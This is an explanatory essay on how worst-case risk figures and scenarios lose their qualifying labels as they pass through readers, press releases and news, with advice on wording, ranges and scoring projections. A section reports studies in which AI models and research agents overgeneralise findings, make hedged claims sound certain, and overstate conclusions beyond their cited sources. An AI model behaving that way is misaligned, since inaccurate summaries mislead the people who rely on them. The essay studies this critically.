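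The S&P 500 at first came close to Citrini's imagined peak and was at 7,821.80 around 12 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's prediction market gives Bitcoin only a 20% chance of hitting $100k* (2026). By 4 December it had dropped about 7% to 7,297.07, and a week earlier it was on track for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026).

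Investors are selling for nearly the opposite reason to the one in the memo, though someone who remembers it might think that its crash has begun. In the memo's story, AI companies prosper while the businesses they disrupt collapse. On 4 December, technology shares led the fall after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, and most shares outside technology held up better. The sell-off would still count towards a "yes" in Kalshi's market if it eventually took the index more than 30% below its level when that market opened.

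## Why readers and reporters lose the label: the experimental evidence

Citrini's preface called the memo a scenario, but some headline writers called it a prediction. Psychologists have studied related mistakes since the 1970s, and other researchers have counted how often qualifications disappear between a scientific paper and the news. Few of these studies used risk scenarios. The closest are one in which students and professional forecasters judged imaginary disasters and one in which people read forecasts of a terrorist attack. Most of the others used elections, football or medical research, so applying their results to "four billion deaths" assumes that people treat such figures the same way.

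### Details that make a story convincing

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 245 Canadian students how likely various events were in the coming year. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and the other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that caused a flood that deadly. The average answer was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together.

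That is the wrong way round, because every flood that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one. Suppose the chance of a large Californian earthquake in a given year is 2%, and the chance that it causes such a flood is 10%. Suppose also that there is a 0.5% chance of a flood that size from some other cause, such as a hurricane, and ignore the tiny chance of both in one year:

Earthquake and flood: 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%

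Flood from any cause: 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7%

If the story adds that the earthquake strikes at night, and half of all earthquakes do, its probability falls again to 0.1%. A further detail can leave the probability unchanged if it was certain anyway, but it can never raise it. The general rule is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, many of whom had used scenarios in their own work. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a break in relations at 0.47%, more than three times as high. The difference was smaller for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, which the forecasters gave a 0.22% chance on its own and a 0.36% chance together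 with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are together. In the flood example, the first probability is 10% and the second is 0.2%. If the 10% comes to mind first, it may pull the answer upwards. A reader who confuses the two in this way has dropped the "if" from a conditional claim, even when the journalist kept it.

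Describing an event with a motive can make it seem more likely, as describing it with a cause can. Students ranked the possible outcomes of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler by likelihood. Of these students, 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. When the description of the killing included a motive, "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did.

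Each person in the flood experiment saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Students who read about a flood in North America may not have thought of a Californian earthquake, which only the longer version mentioned. But people also make the mistake when they see both options together. In the best-known example, 142 students read about Linda, a fictional woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller".

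Fewer people got it wrong when they had to choose which statement to bet on (56%). When people instead rated each statement on a scale, 82% of ordinary students made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that such errors can disappear when the question is about frequencies, an argument Collins examines in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. But asking for percentages doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked another group what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. In this group, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question.

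The same bias may explain why AI researchers' median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys was higher for disaster from losing control of AI than for disaster from AI in general.

Tversky and Kahneman thought planners should keep using scenarios, which could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but not as the main way of estimating probabilities. Each link added to a clear chain of causes, like Citrini's path from cancelled software subscriptions to a mortgage crisis, makes the story more persuasive but less probable.

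### Imagining one outcome and forgetting the others

Merely imagining an outcome may also lead people to expect it. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1976, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the other group did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

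Carroll's second experiment had a more mixed result. In it, 93 students made predictions about a college football team that had been champions the season before. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game than those who imagined a bad one, but the effect did not appear in their predictions of the team's win-loss record.

Koehler reviewed many experiments in which people imagined or explained a possible outcome, and found that they generally became more confident in it (*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, 1991). To picture an outcome, people temporarily assume that it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. This changes which evidence they look for and how they judge it, and they pay less attention to other possibilities.

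If imagining the events of a long scenario also makes them seem more likely, the two endings of *AI 2027* would only partly offset the effect. Someone who reads both imagines humanity surviving as well as dying out, but imagines superintelligent AI arriving in 2027 both times. This is an inference from studies of much more ordinary events. Carter and Ford both had a real chance of winning, whereas someone who tries to picture human extinction and can't see how it would happen might become *less* worried.

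*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes another experiment that is closer to risk analysis. Students saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with six groups of causes, such as battery and ignition faults, and a seventh called "all other problems". They estimated what share of failures each group caused. Those who saw the full diagram gave 7.8% to "all other problems". Those who saw a version without three of the groups should have given it 46.8% to cover the missing causes, but they gave it only about twice 7.8%. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing causes.

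A report that describes three routes to a disaster could therefore make readers overestimate those three and neglect the others. In a follow-up, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start overall. Describing more ways for something to fail can make failure seem more likely even when the actual risk is the same.

### Talking about a remote danger

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Slovic and colleagues concluded that discussing an unlikely hazard, as a published worst case does, may make it easier to imagine and remember, and so make it seem riskier, regardless of the evidence.

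Slovic and colleagues illustrated this with an example rather than testing it in an experiment. The example was the debate about recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Researchers in the field publicly raised the remote possibility of contamination by newly created organisms and at first won praise for it. But then, as a writer called Rosenberg put it in a passage Slovic and colleagues quote, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical, and the scientists who had raised them came to be seen as villains.

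Diseases killed about 16 times as many Americans as accidents did, but two newspapers on opposite coasts ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. People's estimates of how often each cause killed correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the newspapers reported. The link remained strong after allowing for how common each cause really was. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that newspapers shape fears, because editors may also print what readers already worry about.

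People can also underestimate a hazard because it is hard to imagine. Slovic and colleagues cite a study of people living on flood plains, who tended to treat the worst flood they could remember as the worst possible. Telling them about a larger flood might bring their estimate closer to the truth. The tendency to judge a hazard by how easily it comes to mind makes a worst case risky to publish, but it can also be a good reason to publish one.

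### A story next to a probability

Most worst cases in the news come without a probability, and adding one may not inform every reader. *Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers Varying in Numeracy* (Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters, 2009) reports two studies that gave people both a stated probability and a written account of the evidence behind it. The studies also measured participants' *numeracy*, the ability to understand and use numbers.

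In one of the experiments, 58 participants read simulated intelligence forecasts of a possible terrorist attack, according to slides published by Decision Research, a research institute in Oregon. Each forecast included a narrative and a worst case of 1,000 deaths and injuries and $50 million of damage. The stated chance of an attack was 1%, 5% or 10%.

The expected harm was ten times as great at 10% as at 1%, so a reader who used the numbers should have found the 10% forecasts far more worrying. The more numerate participants used the stated probability when they judged how likely an attack was, but the judgments of the less numerate did not vary with it and relied more on their impression of the story.

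This is the most direct test of how people read a worst case. The result is more troubling because 91% of the 58 participants were graduate students, so even the less numerate were well educated. The sample was too small to show how large the effect is among the public. The forecasts came with a probability, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the label is only a phrase such as "scenario, not a prediction". But it suggests that some readers may judge the danger by the story even when a risk report includes a probability.

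### From the paper to the press release to the news

Readers can also miss a qualification because nobody passed it on. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) investigated who was responsible for exaggerated health news. They compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted.

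They looked for advice that went beyond the paper's, claims about cause and effect based only on a correlation, and conclusions about humans from research on animals or cells. They ranked claims about cause and effect by their wording, with "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" near the bottom, "might increase cancer risk" higher, and "increases cancer risk" at the top. They counted a press release as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher than the paper's.

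Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives both sets of results:

| Type of exaggeration | Years | Press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated after an exaggerated release | News stories that exaggerated after a faithful release |
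|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause and effect | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Cause and effect | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to humans | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to humans | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The results for causal claims and animal research held up well, but the result for advice did not. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the problem was their definition of exaggerated advice. If a paper linked chocolate to better health and a journalist sensibly added that readers should not eat too much, the researchers had to count that as exaggeration.

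Neither study proves that press releases cause exaggerated news, because press officers and journalists may independently exaggerate an exciting finding. But much of the overstatement was already in the press releases. The University of Exeter's own press office likewise presented the actuaries' 50% loss of GDP as a prediction before any journalist wrote about it.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, found that press officers made fewer overstated claims about causes after the 2014 study, though other changes over the same years could have contributed.

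Readers may miss the label even when reporters keep the exact wording. Bratton and colleagues cite research showing that readers did not consistently distinguish "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with". This suggests that many readers could also miss the differences between "possible", "plausible" and "projected" in a risk report, though it doesn't mean that they mistake "might" for "will".

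News also passes through several hands, and small losses add up. Suppose each writer who repeats a figure has an 80% chance of keeping its label, and each works only from the version before. The chance that the label survives five retellings is:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

Once a writer cuts the label, even a careful later writer can restore it only by going back to the original report. Many of the people who repeated the actuaries' figure of four billion had probably never seen the table.

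### When an AI system writes the summary

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether chatbots also drop qualifications. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for three changes: a result for a particular group turned into a general statement, the past tense into the present, or a finding into a recommendation.

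In one case, researchers found that specified weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. An AI summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases when summarising research, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they drew broad conclusions. Asking models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some of the models with human experts summarising the same medical articles, and the models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were almost five times as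 high. The experts were writing for other doctors, so they may have been more careful than a press officer would be. Peters and Chin-Yee also counted a change of tense as overgeneralising, although some of those changes would not mislead anyone.

Newer models have the same weakness. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models preserved the certainty of a sentence when they rewrote it. When asked to rewrite scientific findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of them, making 32% sound more certain and 24% less. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, making 15% sound more certain and 31% less. An AI judge compared the sentences. It agreed with the average human view better than a typical individual did, though people often disagreed about which sentence sounded more certain.

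Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had made 20% of sentences from radiology reports more certain after one round and 40% after five. If every sentence had an independent 20% chance of becoming more certain in each round and never changed back, the second figure would have been about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The lower figure probably means that some sentences are less prone to the change than others, or that later rounds sometimes undo it. Explicitly asking the models to preserve certainty made increases and decreases about equally common, but around 40% of the rewritten scientific findings still differed from the original in certainty.

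AI research agents, which read many web pages and write a report with citations, have a harder job. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven of them on four sets of questions. Another AI system collected evidence for and against each main conclusion from the sources that the agent had cited, then scored how far the conclusion went beyond that evidence. The table shows how often it was materially stronger or broader than the sources justified:

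| System | Overstated conclusions, lowest to highest of the four sets |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| DR Tulu | 59–69% |
| QUEST | 55–73% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The percentages depend on the AI judge and how hard it searched for contrary evidence, but the differences between systems are large. Part of the problem is that some agents hardly read their sources. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, so it could easily miss a warning on the rest.

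A preference for broad, unqualified statements may also play a part. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 favoured such statements for reporting science, whereas the human respondents clearly disliked them.

All these tests used research findings, not worst-case scenarios or tables of severity thresholds, so they don't show how often a chatbot summarising such a source would turn "over 4 billion deaths" into a forecast. But a model that changes "may" to "is" in a medical report could easily make that mistake too.

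### Who gains from dropping the label

Not every lost label is an accident. Journalists, campaigners and critics can all have reasons to treat a scenario as a prediction.

Research on press releases gives only weak support to the idea that exaggeration attracts attention, which is the supposed reason a sub-editor might pick the bigger number from a range. In 2011, news organisations covered 57% of the releases that exaggerated a cause and 50% of those that did not, a difference that could easily be chance. In 2014–15 the figures were 57% and 56%. However, a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

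Caveats didn't seem to put journalists off. Among the 2011 press releases about causes, 69% of those with a caveat got coverage, compared with 51% of those without, although few releases had one. In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) tested the common assumption that caveats reduce coverage, this time with releases from scientific journals.

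These studies measured whether a news organisation ran a story, not how many people read or shared it. They also covered everyday health research, where few claims are as striking as the death of half of humanity. The idea that the largest number gets the most attention therefore rests more on cases such as Coxon's "2030" than on experiments, though a sub-editor who believes it still has a reason to print that number.

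Campaigners want people to act, and a prediction is a stronger reason to act than a possibility. Roger Hallam's supporters, for example, named their group after the 4 billion figure without calling it a severity threshold. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) suspects AI companies of a similar motive. In October 2026 Axios reported that they were rehearsing for the aftermath of a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water, while "racing to educate members of Congress". Lawson argues that through such exercises the companies present a story they want legislators to hear, and that the news media then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat.

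Lawson makes a good point about the media, because a rehearsal shows that people are worried but isn't evidence that they are right. The motive is harder to prove, since people who sincerely expected an attack would also rehearse for it and warn Congress. If, as Lawson says, the companies expected the event within 6 to 12 months, they had made a forecast, and reporters were entitled to call it one.

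Opponents of a policy gain from the same misreading. Suppose experts publish a worst case with a 1% chance of happening. A critic who calls it their prediction has a 99% chance of seeing it "fail", without finding any fault in their work. President Trump used this tactic against RCP8.5 when he announced that its projections were wrong. Even careful critics can do this by accident. Lawson mentions a 1996 exercise by the research organisation RAND in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks, then remarks that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses in the present war. RAND wrote that scenario to help plan research spending, so the remark doesn't count against it as it would against a forecast.

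The two sides of such an argument disagree about whether the number is true, but both of their cases depend on reading it as a prediction. That leaves the number's publishers to correct that reading, and they benefit from the attention too.

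## Methods that keep a figure and its label together

People who publish a risk figure can't control who repeats it, but they do choose its wording and what they print beside it. Researchers have tested some of these choices in experiments. The one with the best evidence is printing a number right next to the word that describes it, which takes almost no extra work.

### Printing the number beside the word

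The IPCC states many of its findings in *calibrated language*, ordinary words to which it has given fixed meanings:

| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* points out that authors who can't agree on a single number may still agree on a word such as "likely". But readers have their own ideas of what "likely" means, and few look up the official definition. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to put numbers on the likelihood terms in sentences from an IPCC report. People's answers differed significantly from the IPCC's definitions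 even when they had those definitions in front of them.

In a much larger later study, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues collected almost 11,000 responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. They randomly divided people into two groups. One saw the IPCC's sentences as published and could consult the table of definitions. The other saw the range next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". According to Verma, Howgego and Padma of the news site SciDev.Net, 27% of the first group and 40% of the second understood the terms as the IPCC meant them.

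People tended to read all the IPCC's probability terms as closer to 50% than intended. This makes a worst case labelled "very unlikely" seem more probable, because people take the label to mean more than the IPCC's upper limit of 10%.

Even with the number in front of them, most people gave an answer outside the official range. David Budescu, the lead researcher, suspects that their own beliefs about the climate influenced their answers. The overlapping definitions may also be at fault. "Likely" covers 66% to 100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely".

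American intelligence agencies use a standard called ICD 203, whose seven terms don't overlap. In it, "very unlikely" means 5–20%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested it on 924 people, about half of them Australian, using sentences from published intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities that they thought the authors could mean, and the researchers measured how far this range overlapped with the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, for example, the two ranges share the 10 points from 5 to 15, out of the 19 points from 1 to 20 that they cover together:

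10 / 19 ≈ 53%

The average overlap was 32% for people who saw only the words and 66% for those who also saw the range in brackets. A link to the definitions and a box that popped up under the mouse pointer made little difference. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the box, and in an earlier study by Budescu's team, participants clicked on a link to the definitions only one time in eight. The actuaries' note that referred readers of their risk table to two earlier pages was probably no more effective.

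Printing the range also helps because organisations define the same words differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the IPCC, 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% to NATO. American intelligence analysts call a 15% chance "very unlikely", while the IPCC calls it "unlikely".

In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, Budescu (2016) urged the panel to print a numerical range with every probability term and to move the boundaries of those ranges closer to what people already think the words mean. Definitions that Budescu's team derived from American answers matched about 40% of British and Australian answers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. Moving the boundaries would make "very likely" mean something different in new reports than in old ones, a drawback that printing the ranges doesn't have.

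Verma and colleagues asked two Indian IPCC authors about the proposal, and they disagreed. Shreekant Gupta thought the panel should consider it carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for it, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the existing terms. The lack of serious objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood the terms, since people who misread a word usually don't know it. The IPCC was still using its 2010 framework when *Confident likely or both* examined three of the panel's later special reports.

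### When the unlikely thing happens

The evidence suggests that experts are more likely to look foolish after an unexpected outcome if they gave the chance in words than if they gave a number, although they may worry that a number is riskier. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, describes an experiment in which 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of the chance that lava would travel 3.5 km. Depending on the group, the forecast was "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone further than 3.5 km.

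An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so the forecast may have been good. The expert still lost credibility in all four groups. The loss was largest with "unlikely" alone and smallest with "20%" alone. It was significantly larger when the number followed the word in brackets than when the number appeared by itself.

Jenkins and colleagues think that "unlikely" directs attention to the event not happening, so people are more surprised when it does. In related experiments, people saw a chart of past outcomes and completed sentences such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance greater than any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never". Budescu's finding that people overestimate low probabilities seems to contradict this, but the tasks were different. Both results give a reason not to use "unlikely" without a number.

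They also suggest changing Budescu's advice slightly by putting the number first. People who read "20% likelihood (unlikely)" judged the failed forecast significantly less wrong than those who read only "unlikely".

In two more experiments, about floods and forest fires, the expert lost no more credibility by giving a range, "10–30%", than by saying "20%". But the wording made no overall difference to whether people would evacuate or how much they would pay for insurance. The benefit was to the expert's reputation. The disasters were also imaginary, and participants read about them online.

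Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one described as having "a small probability", although both phrases mean a low chance. For a worst case, "There is a small probability, about 5%, that the dam will fail" is therefore probably better than "The dam is unlikely to fail (5%)".

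### Caveats that reach the newspaper

All these experiments gave the wording directly to readers, but most people see risk figures in the news, where a journalist may already have cut the qualification. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better press releases would lead to better stories.

Nine British press offices sent researchers 312 press releases about health research before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" for a study that had found only a correlation. For the second, they suggested adding an explicit statement, such as that the study could not show whether wine was the cause of the higher cancer risk. The third group got both kinds of suggestion, and the fourth got a change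 that didn't affect the meaning, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press officers could accept or reject any suggestion. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories about the releases.

The randomised comparison showed only small effects. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases with suggested wording and 52% without. Stories contained a statement about cause and effect in 15% of cases when the researchers had suggested one and 10% when they had not, a difference that could have been due to chance.

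One reason is that many press officers were already writing carefully and others rejected the suggestions, so the groups ended up with similar releases. About 40% of the releases in the groups with a suggested statement contained one in the end, as did 17% of the others. When Adams and colleagues instead compared stories according to what the final release had contained, they found much larger differences. These are the results for studies that had found only a correlation:

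| Cautious element | Stories with it when the release had it | Stories with it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious headline | 56% | 23% |
| Cautious main claim | 64% | 34% |
| Explicit caveat | 20% | 1% |

This comparison isn't randomised. Careful press officers may deal with careful journalists, for instance. But the two analyses fit together better than they seem to. If a statement in the release raises the share of stories with one by about 20 percentage points, and the trial raised the share of releases with one by 23 points, the expected effect is:

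0.23 × 20 ≈ 4.6 percentage points

The trial found a difference of 5 points. The randomised result is weak mainly because the trial changed so few releases, and it is not evidence that caveats are dropped.

Journalists also did not seem to avoid cautious releases. About 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate wording. Releases whose final text included an explicit statement about causality were covered more often than the rest (66% compared with 52%), though that comparison was not randomised either.

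The most useful result for risk figures is that stories kept caution more often when it was part of a release's main claim than when it was a separate caveat (second and third rows of the table). Nearly two-thirds kept it in the claim, while four in five left out the caveat. Some of those stories would have been cautious anyway, but the increase was still 30 percentage points for caution in the claim and 19 for a separate caveat. The trial tested claims about causes, so it is only indirect evidence about death tolls. It suggests that if a publisher writes "4,000 deaths a day" in one sentence and "this is a scenario" in the next, news stories will usually leave out the second sentence.

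### Ranges, percentiles and conditions

The condition a figure depends on should go in the same sentence as the figure, preferably before it, as in "If nobody changes their behaviour, deaths could reach 4,000 a day." A journalist can still cut the condition, but has to do it deliberately.

Publishers should also give the range, starting with the central estimate if they have one. In July 2020 several British newspapers warned that lockdown might cause 200,000 extra deaths. According to Full Fact, they reported that up to 25,000 people could die within six months because of delays to treatment, without mentioning that the estimate started at 12,000. They also reported as many as 12,000 avoidable deaths a year from the recession. The range for that figure began at 600, and only the Telegraph said explicitly that 12,000 was the upper limit.

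"Up to" is also vague about where in a range the number falls. Suppose a model runs 1,000 times and produces a different death toll each time. The highest 25 results lie above the 95% range, and the highest 250 lie above the middle half. A newspaper could report the top of either range as "up to", although ten times as many results exceed the second figure as the first. For the top of the 95% range, "a figure that the model exceeded in 1 run out of 40" is clumsy but clear.

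Readers also need to know what a percentage is a percentage of. *How the public and professional partners make sense of information about risk* (Kashefi and Walker, 2009) reviewed research for England's Environment Agency, which was considering whether to put probabilities in flood warnings. They found that people generally understand "a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow", and that some of the confusion arises because forecasters haven't made clear what the 30% refers to. During one American hurricane season, people also consistently misread a graphic of where the storm might go as showing where it would go. Kashefi and Walker concluded that no single format works best for everyone.

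There is less evidence that publishing the central case beside the worst one changes the coverage. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who modelled the pandemic for the British government, told Full Fact that he couldn't recall a single example of the media not jumping on the worst case. He said he didn't think "we've cracked" how to interpret it. A central case still gives a careful reporter something better to lead with, and lets a reader who checks the source see how far the worst case is from what the experts expect.

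### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Many planners publish several scenarios without saying how likely each one is. Climate researchers argued about this in the journal Nature in 2001, after the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios without probabilities. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers need to know the odds, and that if experts don't supply them, readers will make up their own, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that scientists normally get probabilities from repeated experiments or observations. That isn't possible for this century's emissions, because the century happens only once and its emissions depend on what people choose to do.

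The British government takes the second view. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for ministries to test their policies against, and states that estimating the likelihood of each is "outside the scope". AI progress slows in two of them, continues in two, and accelerates sharply in the fifth, "Take-Off", in which AI systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks.

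A reader who treated the five scenarios as equally likely would give slower progress 40%, continued progress 40% and take-off 20%. Those numbers reflect only how many scenarios the officials wrote about each. The officials built the original set with the same method in 2023. They combined high and low outcomes for five uncertainties, which gave 2⁵ = 32 possible futures, and discarded the inconsistent ones, which left 13. Experts, who were not asked which futures were most probable, then voted for the five that were most diverse and informative.

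The scenarios are otherwise well labelled. The foreword calls them "not predictions", the summary explains that they assume no intervention by the UK government, and both points appear again later. But the officials also write that the real future "will include elements from each scenario", which is a bold prediction. Their key findings mix the scenarios with forecasts, such as the claim that AI systems "will likely" operate more autonomously by 2030, without defining "likely". The scenario summaries are in the present tense: "AI progress takes off, and misaligned systems pose severe risks." The label is lost when someone copies that sentence alone. Starting the sentence with "In this scenario" would fix this.

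The history of RCP8.5 supports Schneider. Its designers gave it no likelihood, and other scientists then called it "business as usual", which implied that it was likely. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that no record of past centuries could supply the odds, but that rules out only measured frequencies. Experts can still say how likely they think a scenario is, as long as they call it a judgement.

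Their point about choice is harder to answer. A 30% chance that a minister will raise carbon taxes is of little use to the minister, who makes that decision. A forecaster can instead leave the decision open and give odds for everything else, as in "If governments keep today's policies, there is a 25% chance of more than 4°C by 2150." Zeke Hausfather's estimates for the new climate scenarios take roughly this form.

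The probability should also apply to a range of outcomes, because a detailed story has almost no chance of happening exactly as written. "Take-Off has a 5% chance" would leave readers wondering how much of the story had to happen. "There is a 5% chance that AI will outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030" is a claim that people can check and argue about.

### Scoring a projection after the event

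The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub found a way to test its figures without claiming they were forecasts. Publishers who refuse to call their figures predictions can otherwise seem to be avoiding any test.

In most rounds, the Hub's modellers worked with four scenarios, formed by combining two levels of one uncertainty with two of another, such as high or low vaccination and a more or less infectious variant. Howerton and colleagues later excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant took over. They then compared each scenario's assumptions with vaccination records and with what researchers had since learned about the variants, and kept the closest one or two scenarios. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. After making this selection, they compared the projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths with the real ones.

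They needed a score that would not reward a team for giving an enormous range that was bound to contain the answer. The usual solution is to add the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a 95% range, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which it missed, and a lower total is better. Suppose the real number of hospital admissions is 3,500:

Range of 1,000 to 5,000: 4,000 + 0 = 4,000

Range of 2,000 to 3,000: 1,000 + 40 × 500 = 21,000

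The narrow range looks more expert but scores far worse. The Hub used a weighted average of such scores for ranges of different widths.

By this measure, its combined projections were 39% better for hospital admissions and 58% better for deaths than a simple assumption that the numbers would stay level. They did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, which used newer data. They also identified only 24% of the weeks in which numbers were rising.

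Howerton and colleagues also checked whether the scenarios closest to reality produced the best projections, as they should have if the models were good. They did in 24 of 42 comparisons. In the other 18, the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons, because a mistaken assumption cancelled out a fault in the model. A critic or defender who only compares a scenario's death toll with the real one would miss this.

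The method has weaknesses. The team had no good data on some assumptions, including how restrictions had changed. Choosing the best scenario in hindsight also gives the projections an advantage over a forecaster, who has only one attempt. The team suggests that rerunning the models with the actual vaccination figures and variants might be better.

Other groups can now copy the approach more easily. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* describes shared software for collecting and scoring the work of several modelling teams. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* advises American health departments to distinguish forecasts from scenarios before using either.

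### Publishing assumptions and correcting mistakes

Outsiders can score a projection only if they know its assumptions. After the slides of 31 October 2020, Britain's statistics regulator asked officials to publish the assumptions of any model they quote in public. The regulator oversees only official statistics, but a professional body or a company could adopt the same rule.

A number's source is also part of its label, for hopeful figures as much as frightening ones. Stan (2026) reports in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, disclosed in November 2026 that a figure of £400 billion for AI's boost to the economy came from a report "commissioned by Google". The government now expects £120 billion by 2030. People would have wanted to know about Google's interest in the subject when they first heard the larger figure, even though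 that interest doesn't make the figure wrong.

Corrections help the next person who checks, but they rarely reach everyone who saw the original. The IFoA clarified its "four billion deaths" table about a year and a half after the report, by which time a campaign had named itself after the figure. A fast correction can do more. The day after Full Fact published its article on Covid modelling, it added a note explaining that a "prediction interval" is a technical term for the uncertainty around a result, and that a model can have one without being a prediction. The modellers could have prevented that confusion by calling the interval a "range of uncertainty".

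### Whether to publish the worst number at all

Some officials would rather not mention a worst case, even with a clear label. Peter Sandman, the consultant who wrote about "the hunger for a number" during the bird flu scare, argues against them in *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004). Many of his clients wanted to keep the public calm, and they told him that people didn't need to know, that people might panic, or that it was wrong to speculate.

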